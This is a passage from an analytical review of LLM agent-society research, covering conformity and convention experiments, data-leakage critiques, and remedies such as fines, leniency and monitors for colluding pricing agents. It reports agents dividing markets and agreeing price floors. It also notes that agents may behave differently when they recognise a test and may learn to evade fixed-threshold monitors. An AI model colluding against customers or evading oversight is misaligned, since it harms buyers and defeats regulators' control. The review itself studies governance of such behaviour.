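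The friends-and-enemies experiment tested Fritz Heider's balance theory, which includes the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The original prompt listed who liked whom and asked each agent whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. The auditors attribute much of the fall in balanced relationships to hiding the theory, but their new design also hid who liked whom. An agent that doesn't know two others are enemies has no reason to take sides. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing agents the relationships while disguising the theory, perhaps by describing the agents as companies that can sign or cancel trade agreements.

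The herding experiment used GPT-4o-mini and 2,152 questions. In the original, the prompt stated how many other agents had chosen each answer. In the rerun, the model talked to agents that favoured a particular answer and had to infer the consensus. The auditors report an odds ratio of 1.54 between the two designs. For example, if the model switched 30 per cent of its answers after a conversation, this ratio would mean it switched about 40 per cent after seeing a count. Herding was weaker overall in the rerun and disappeared in some conditions.

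Experiments such as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's also reported the choices of invented participants, so their results may overstate how much agents would follow a majority they met in conversation. However, the rerun made the majority harder to see, and people would probably also follow a majority less if they had to work out what it thought.

In the original network experiment, each new agent saw how many friends every existing member had. A few agents became very popular, as happens in many human networks. In the rerun, new agents chatted with everyone and chose friends based on their impressions, and a few agents still became very popular. The auditors could not distinguish the two patterns statistically, although the rerun had only 300 agents instead of 2,500 and its estimates were imprecise. A study can therefore break several principles and still reach a conclusion that holds up.

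Four of the five results changed, but this rate may not hold across the field because the auditors deliberately chose studies that had public code, made claims about people, and broke either minimal control or unawareness. They also used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B.

### The dispute over shared conventions

The best-known argument about recognition concerns *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In the study, 24 copies of a model played a naming game. At each step, the program paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five rounds, and the prompt never mentioned a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group eventually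 settled on one letter.

Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With no memory of earlier rounds, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third round it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, because it responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, an agent chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. M then appeared in more successful rounds, which strengthened its lead.

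Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias among individually unbiased agents. "Unbiased" here describes only an agent's first choice. Their figures for each possible history show that a single agent's responses to experience were already biased, so a thorough test of one agent could have detected the bias. Interaction still mattered because it supplied the histories and turned a slight preference into a group convention.

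They also added agents that always played the losing letter. These committed agents could overturn a convention, but the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. The first is that the simulation cut an agent's list of words to the matching one after each success, which made further matches more likely by design. The second is data leakage, meaning that a model uses information it should not have in a test. They showed the game's prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would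 converge on one option. The agents might therefore be reproducing training data about such games, which would produce the same results as emergent behaviour would.

The usual check for memorised text would not show whether a model already knows how coordination games work, because it can know this without having memorised any particular prompt. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) illustrates the check with a model that can finish a sentence from a mathematics test word for word, which suggests that it has seen the test.

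Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that repeating a successful choice does not explain why the whole group agrees. If one pair settles on Q and another on M, and everyone sticks to their letter, the group stays divided. When they asked models about the game, every answer assumed a single opponent, so the agents were apparently not aiming for a group-wide convention. They also argue that no textbook predicts which letter will win, and that agents merely following a script for stable conventions should have resisted the committed minority. In some Llama 3.1 groups, the agents abandoned the weaker letter even when no committed agents were present.

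The reply is convincing about the group, but less so about the individual agents. In its second round, Llama 3.1 repeated a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time, the same strategy that the models in Barrie and Törnberg's test recommended. Llama 3.1 could easily have learned this habit from game theory texts. The convention nevertheless arose because agents applied their habits to different experiences, and no agent needed to know the outcome in advance. The study is therefore good evidence that agent groups form conventions, but weaker evidence that they do so for the same reasons as people.

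### Changing the rules of a famous game

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game is enough, because a model can still recognise its structure. They suggest inventing a new game, but then nobody knows how people would play it. As a compromise, Bin Tareaf kept familiar games but changed the payoffs so that the famous result was no longer advantageous. The tests covered 12 fairly small open models.

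In the altered ultimatum game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A player who wanted the most points would reject every offer below 40 and accept every offer above it. Only one model switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Another, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. People usually start rejecting offers below about a third, so this model may have been repeating a human result even though rejecting now earned more points.

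The same model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma altered so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff. It cooperated in the first nine rounds but betrayed its partner in 32 per cent of final rounds. Last-round betrayal is common in the ordinary game, but here it gained the model nothing, so memory is again the most likely explanation.

Most of the other models did not follow this pattern. Some accepted or rejected almost every offer, which suggests that they didn't understand the game or weren't responding to its payoffs. The experiments therefore include a few cases of apparent recitation but don't show that it is common. Larger models might well adjust to the new rules.

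Bin Tareaf's naming game shows how easily a researcher can misread how agents reach a convention. Six models formed a convention as early as the measure could detect one. In the five with full records, both agents in each of the first 20 pairs chose the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the agents were retrieving an answer rather than negotiating. But when each agent saw the list in a different order, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree instead of 50, and still chose the same name. The agents shared a preference for that name, but they also negotiated, which the fixed order had hidden.

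Flint Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order of their letters. They also found that groups given the whole alphabet always settled on A, and they left A out of the main experiment. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) describes a similar check, in which 2,000 first choices were spread almost evenly over ten letters. Such checks rule out an initial preference for one letter, but the example of Q and M shows that a preference can appear later.

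### Inherited habits or textbook findings

There is good reason to expect language models to show some human social habits, because their training text contains many arguments, apologies, negotiations and changes of mind. Taillandier and colleagues describe this text as carrying traces of how people reason, hesitate and make decisions. A model could learn from it that people often give way when everyone else disagrees, even if the text included nothing about Asch's experiments. The model's conformity would then come from patterns in human behaviour rather than from repeating Asch's findings.

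The text that models are trained on is an incomplete record of human behaviour. People write about some decisions much more than others, and what they say online may differ from what they do. The text also overrepresents Western and English-speaking cultures. Later training makes models more agreeable, which could cause them to conform even if they hadn't learned conformity from human writing.

The two explanations make different predictions. If models inherited human habits, they should behave like people even in unfamiliar situations. If they are reciting findings, they should match people best in famous experiments and less closely when the details change.

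The results of Bin Tareaf's public goods game fit neither explanation well. People start by contributing about half of their money and end at about 15 per cent. In the first round, 8 of 11 models came within 10 percentage points of the human figure. In the last round none did, and seven of them had increased their contributions. The decline is a textbook finding, so a model reciting the literature should have reproduced it, and so should a model that had inherited people's reluctance to keep giving to free-riders. These models seem to share people's idea of a fair opening contribution, but not their reaction to later rounds.

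The PIMMUR paper suggests a more direct test, using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B and Ranke-4B. A model trained only on text from before 1950 could have learned a great deal about people but nothing about Asch's experiments, which came later. If it still abandoned a correct answer when a unanimous majority disagreed, reciting Asch's results would not explain the change. However, such models may be too weak to handle the task, and their errors could look like conformity.

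Having read the research does not make a subject's behaviour unreal, either. Barrie and Törnberg cite a 1991 study in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that game theory predicts. The students' training may have influenced their choices, but the choices were still real.

### The case for simulation

In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept many of the criticisms but consider the problems solvable. They report that GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in effects across 70 experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to an agent. The agents reproduced the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later.

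These results are impressive, but they mostly concern individuals. Bin Tareaf notes that even the strongest agent designs do worse in interactive economic games. A model may also predict a behaviour without showing it, just as a psychologist may correctly predict that most people will follow a crowd without following it herself. Anthis and colleagues recommend asking a model to predict behaviour as an expert instead of playing a person, because this may reduce sycophancy.

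They name five problems: too little variety, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, sycophancy, poor performance in new situations, and "alienness". Alienness means producing human-like results by a process unlike a human one. For example, some small language models use trigonometry to do the kind of addition used on a clock face, which can't be seen from their answers alone.

Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. This seems reasonable, since a simulation might suggest, for instance, that hiding vote counts would make committee members more independent, which researchers could then test on real committees.

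### Claims about people and claims about agents

The claim that agents behave like people is separate from the claim that groups of agents fail in a particular way. The PIMMUR audit addresses the first claim and states that its principles do not apply to studies that only examine how a group of machines behaves. Flint Ashery and colleagues likewise state that they do not treat models as substitutes for people, and Lee and colleagues argue that societies of agents deserve study in their own right.

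A feature that would be a flaw in a study of people may be acceptable in a study of agents. Five copies of one model are a realistic model of a company that uses five copies to assess loan applications, though they are a poor substitute for a human jury. If selling agents keep prices high because their training data described cartels, their customers still pay too much, even though the result is weak evidence about shopkeepers. An instruction to maximise profit may also affect the result, but many owners would give their agents that instruction.

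A study of agents has to resemble the situation it is meant to inform, so an agent's response to a prompt that no owner would write is weak evidence about agents in real use. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test than it would in a real market. Researchers can check this by embedding the same decision in an ordinary task, such as restocking a shop, and comparing the results.

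### A checklist for reading a study

- Is the claim about people or about agents? A claim about people needs a human baseline from the same task, and the comparison should cover the spread of behaviour as well as the average. It also matters which people took part. Bin Tareaf's baselines come mostly from Western university students.
- How many independent runs were there? Thirty agents talking in one run produce only one group outcome. If a group fails in three runs out of three, the true failure rate could easily be much lower than 100 per cent, since a rate of 37 per cent would produce this result one time in 20. The same caution applies to Huang and colleagues' small samples. For ten failures in ten runs, the corresponding rate is 74 per cent.
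- Does the prompt describe the expected result? If the experiment could run without a particular sentence, the researchers should try removing it.
- Does the result survive harmless changes in wording? Swapping the order of two actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points in Bin Tareaf's tests. Presenting a persona as a table instead of a sentence stopped another model from forming conventions at all. Taillandier and colleagues also expect a pattern to hold across repeated runs and different models.
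- Who chose the outcome threshold, and when? Researchers should set it before seeing the data and report whether a slightly different one changes the conclusion. Bin Tareaf recorded a convention when 95 per cent of the last 50 interactions matched, so even a group that agreed from the start received a time of 50.
- Can the model name the experiment? If so, the researchers should change the payoffs so that the famous result is no longer the best choice.
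- Would the agents have done the same without contact? Only a no-contact control can show how much of their agreement came from one another.
- Which models did the researchers use? A result from one old or very small model may not apply to the agents that people use now.

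## Human remedies applied to agent groups

Trying human remedies on agents is another way to test the comparison with people. If agents acting as sellers keep prices high for the same reason as a human cartel, the measures that break up cartels should work on them too, and for the same reason. But some remedies work whatever the cause, so a remedy's success alone doesn't show that the two problems share a cause.

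A remedy that is less likely to work can still provide better evidence of a problem's cause. In an invented example, an experimenter thinks it equally likely that two sellers are enforcing a cartel or just following the same pricing rule. A heavy fine for high prices might work 90 per cent of the time on a cartel and 80 per cent of the time on a shared rule, so its success would raise the probability of a cartel only from 50 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent. A remedy that relies on members betraying one another might work 60 per cent of the time on a cartel but only 10 per cent of the time on a shared rule, so its success would raise the probability from 50 to 86 per cent.

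### Measures against cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures people use against collusion into five kinds and proposes an equivalent of each for AI agents.

| Measure | Example among people | Proposed counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from public contracts, prison | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion from a market |
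| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity for the first agent to report, bounties for informers |
| Monitoring and auditing | Checks on bids for suspicious patterns | Checks on agents' messages and actions |
| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new competitors | Hiding rivals' actions, bringing in new agents |
| Governance | Outside observers, staff rotation | Outside review, regular changes of agents and partners |

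They expect four main difficulties:

- Attribution: it may be impossible to say which agent, instruction or part of the training produced the collusion.
- Changeable identity: an owner can copy, reset or slightly alter a punished agent and release it as a new one.
- The boundary with useful cooperation: two delivery agents that share a lorry save fuel, but two that divide up a city's customers are colluding. A rule against all coordination would stop both.
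- Adaptation: agents may learn what the rules detect and avoid only that.

Competition authorities are already familiar with most of these problems, since human cartels also hide and defend themselves as harmless cooperation. Agents differ most in identity, because a firm's directors remember a fine even if the firm changes its name, while an agent may not remember a penalty at all.

### Fines for dividing a market

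In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reported a trial of enforced rules in a Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms each made products A and B. One could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The price of each product was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total amount produced.

If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Prices are about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less, its most profitable output is 60 units. Prices then rise to $70, and each firm earns $1,800 a round. This is market division, a form of collusion in which firms stay out of each other's markets.

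The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit and could not exchange messages. The researchers compared three conditions:

- No governance.
- A written ban in the prompt on collusion, market division and restricting output.
- Enforced public rules. A fixed program looked for signs such as specialisation. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it from the market. Firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing.

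Three of the six pairings used two copies of the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three mixed two of these models. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 per pairing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised beyond the competitive level. At these costs, a competing firm devotes about 64 per cent of its output to its cheaper product. A share above about 84 per cent was enough for a rating of 4, which they call severe.

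| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs rated 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the average rating in all six pairings. The written ban lowered the rating from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

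Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result by deterrence. A penalty deters collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability of punishment, *S* is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the gain from colluding. Here the gain is about $356 per firm per round, so if the rules catch a firm half the time, the penalty must be at least $711. The lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630 and the next is $1,350. A firm that calculated like this would put up with the first fine and stop at the second.

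But the agents may have changed course because of the notices rather than the fines. Each round they read a notice that named the patterns the program checked for and advised them to diversify across products. The fines and the collusion rating used much the same measures, so an agent that followed this advice would also have scored well. The written ban contained no feedback on what a firm was doing wrong. A test that kept the notices but removed the fines would show how much the fines contributed. The fall in profits isn't enough to separate the two explanations, because the fines themselves account for part of it.

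The threat alone was not enough, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 governed runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

### Fines the agents did not know about

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested the opposite arrangement, penalties without notices. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds. A simulated regulator cut the profit shown to each agent, and the cut grew with the size and duration of that agent's overcharging. The penalty follows an economic model by Joseph Harrington, in which damages linked to the overcharge change the price a cartel settles on but fixed fines do not.

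The paper measures prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the prompt that had led to high prices, the average price was 0.57 without regulation, 0.24 with a warning about monitoring, and 0.08 with the hidden damages. Each figure comes from only seven runs.

A search of the agents' plans found no clear sign that they knew about the penalty, so fear of punishment probably doesn't explain the fall in prices. High prices had become less profitable, as they would under a tax. Hidden damages could therefore lower prices whether the sellers were enforcing a cartel or had each found by trial and error that high prices are profitable. The fall helps customers but gives very little evidence about why prices were high. *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the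 Cournot study, argues that more human-like agents will need more human-like methods of alignment. The result complicates that argument, because these agents responded to a penalty without needing to understand it as one.

Fines can also fail. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a "warden" running on the same small model as the sellers decided the fines. The sellers' extra profit fell from 44 to 39 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, a change well within the margin of error. The fines took just a few per cent of profits, which would not deter many people either. The market and the models were different too, so the size of the fines may not fully explain the result.

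### Warnings in prompts

Huang and colleagues conclude that warnings and appeals to fairness are often not enough without enforcement. The Cournot experiment supports this, but Huang and colleagues' own evidence is mixed. None of the three prompts in their price-collusion test contained a warning. In their test of agents avoiding unpleasant tasks, three of six runs failed when the agents were not warned that unassigned tasks meant failure, and one of six failed when they were.

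Instructions not to collude can even backfire. When the small model in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* received them, its average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, close to the monopoly price of $1.93, while its profits fell. That looks more like confusion than defiance. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so results from weak models may understate how effective written rules can be.

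### Leniency for the first to confess

Leniency programmes set cartel members against one another. Suppose two firms each face a fine of 10 million euros, and the authorities have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the cartel unaided. If both keep quiet, each expects to lose 2 million. If one confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays 10 million, so each has a reason to confess before the other does. According to Idowu and colleagues, MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing the existence of the European truck cartel.

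Leniency assumes that cartel members know they have colluded, have evidence of it and will still be there to pay the fine. Anthropic's sellers with a private channel met the first two conditions, because they had agreed on price floors in writing. Two copies that simply follow the same pricing rule have no agreement to confess. As Tran and Yu point out, high prices can arise with no one enforcing them, so some agent markets may have no cartel for leniency to break.

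Idowu and colleagues describe a version that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing programs. A regulator guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. In theory the regulator never has to pay, because all the sellers rush to cut their prices first.

The guarantee would help test whether fear of retaliation keeps prices high, but announcing it also reminds agents that they could undercut their rivals. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, prices were lower when agents received a similar reminder. An experimenter should therefore include a comparison group of sellers who get the reminder without the guarantee. If prices are even lower with the guarantee, fear of a price war was probably helping to keep them high.

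### Penalties that start small

Ostrom found that communities sharing a resource often punish a first offence lightly. A light penalty suits people who broke a rule by mistake or in an emergency, and it shows everyone else that somebody is watching.

The warnings, fines and suspensions in the Cournot experiment follow the same pattern. Each firm could also see whether its rival was under review or paying penalties, much as villagers know who has been caught. However, a program designed by the researchers imposed the rules, whereas Ostrom's communities could change their own rules and often enforced them too. Agents may be less inclined to enforce rules themselves, since the models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game rewarded one another more often than they punished one another.

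The experiment also does not show that starting with a small penalty helped, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not compare the rising penalties with a flat fine. A mild first penalty could still give agents useful information, since an agent that has gradually come to make only one product may not have noticed that this counts as dividing the market.

### Dissenters and independent first votes

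One dissenter can greatly reduce conformity in people. When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, participants made a quarter as many mistakes as against a unanimous majority. Their errors also fell sharply, to 9 per cent, when the dissenter's answer was even further from the truth than the majority's. Such a dissenter provides no evidence for the right answer, so the improvement must have come from the break in unanimity.

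Adding a dissenter that gives a different wrong answer, as Asch did, could separate two explanations of conformity in agents. If an agent treats the others' answers as evidence, the dissenter should reduce conformity only slightly, by making the majority look less reliable. If the dissenter reduces conformity about as much as it did among Asch's participants, then unanimity is an important condition for conformity in agents as well as people.

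Among people, assigning someone to disagree is less effective than having a sincere dissenter. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissent led to more original ideas than a devil's advocate did. This difference might matter less for agents because their roles usually come from a prompt.

The closest trial of an assigned dissenter so far is Huang and colleagues' smartphone experiment. In four runs, the moderator began with the right answer while most of the agents favoured the wrong one, and it gave in to the majority every time. But the moderator was free to change its mind, whereas an assigned dissenter would keep objecting. Giving one agent a clear duty worked better in Srinivasan and colleagues' programming groups, where naming a safety lead made the sepsis program much safer on average.

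Independent first votes work in human groups by getting people to commit to an answer. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people who wrote down their answers before hearing the others conformed much less. Agents don't need that commitment, because the group can count the answers they gave before any discussion. If counting those answers removes the mistake, the likely cause was the agents' influence on one another. If the first votes are already unanimous and wrong, the agents probably share a blind spot, and more independence between copies will not help.

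### Reputation and resets

Anthropic compares reputation to a tax on manipulation. Like any tax, it works only if people cannot easily escape it.

If cheating a customer brings in $300 once and a good record is worth $1,000 in future sales, a seller that has to keep its name does better by staying honest. But if its owner can register a new name for free and customers trust newcomers immediately, the seller can cheat, change names and lose nothing. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that cheap new names hurt honest newcomers, who must start out distrusted. A marketplace could instead ask every new agent for a $500 deposit and keep it if the agent cheats.

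Idowu and colleagues describe trust scores that make agents with bad records less likely to get valuable work. The scores could help even if no agent knows its own, because dishonest agents would make fewer sales and their owners might replace them. Reputation would then work by selection, whereas people often behave well to avoid a bad reputation.

### Who should pay

Penalties on owners can discourage collusion even when their agents remember nothing. A fine can influence an agent only through what the agent sees, such as a lower profit figure or a notice in its prompt, and resetting the agent erases that information. But the owner has still lost the money, and can respond by changing the agent's instructions, choosing another model or no longer using agents to set prices.

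*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* goes further, proposing that a firm's use of reasoning agents for market decisions be treated as implying an intention to collude unless the firm can show, by testing the agents' behaviour, that they compete. Idowu and colleagues, however, worry about unfairly penalising firms for behaviour they never programmed. A reasonable compromise would be to make firms repay overcharges in every case, without requiring proof of what an agent intended, and to fine only those that ignored warnings or failed to test their agents.

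Sometimes someone other than the owner is better placed to fix the problem. A model's developer is better placed when training has made the model inclined to form cartels, and a marketplace operator is when sellers need a trustworthy record of one another's identities. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) organises its recommendations by who can act. An organisation that runs all the agents can change any of them. In a shared marketplace, it depends on rules agreed with others, and on the open internet there may be no authority.

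### Courts and arbiters

A court can settle a dispute because it is independent of both sides and can enforce its decision. Some of Anthropic's agents held a contest to settle their conflicting orders, but it was not independent, because the agent that proposed it expected to win. Other agents called in a human, whose role was closer to that of a court.

An agent can also act as the arbiter. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched for security faults in software and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 faults, but the experiment had no comparison group without an arbiter, so the arbiter's contribution is unknown. An arbiter that runs on the same model as the other agents may also make the same mistakes. The Cournot experiment avoided this problem by using a program with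 fixed thresholds, although these are easier for agents to learn and evade.

### Adding outsiders

Bringing in outsiders can help groups of both people and agents, but through different processes. Janis advised leaders to invite outside experts to challenge a close-knit group, partly to weaken the members' wish for unanimity. Adding different models to a group of copies helps even if no agent cares about unanimity, because the models make somewhat different mistakes. At the error correlations Fortuna and Bertalanič measured, 30 copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent agents, and 30 different models would be equivalent to about 1.7.

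Mixing models did not prevent market division. In the ungoverned markets that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied, pairs of different models had an average collusion rating of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. Dividing the market was profitable for either model, so there was no shared mistake for a different model to correct.

A new competitor can help against collusion because it changes what is profitable. When a fourth mobile operator entered the French market in 2012, the other three launched cheaper brands that they had held back. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level pushed the agents' prices below the new competitive level. But an extra seller also makes a market without collusion more competitive, so lower prices after it enters are not evidence that the others had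 been colluding.
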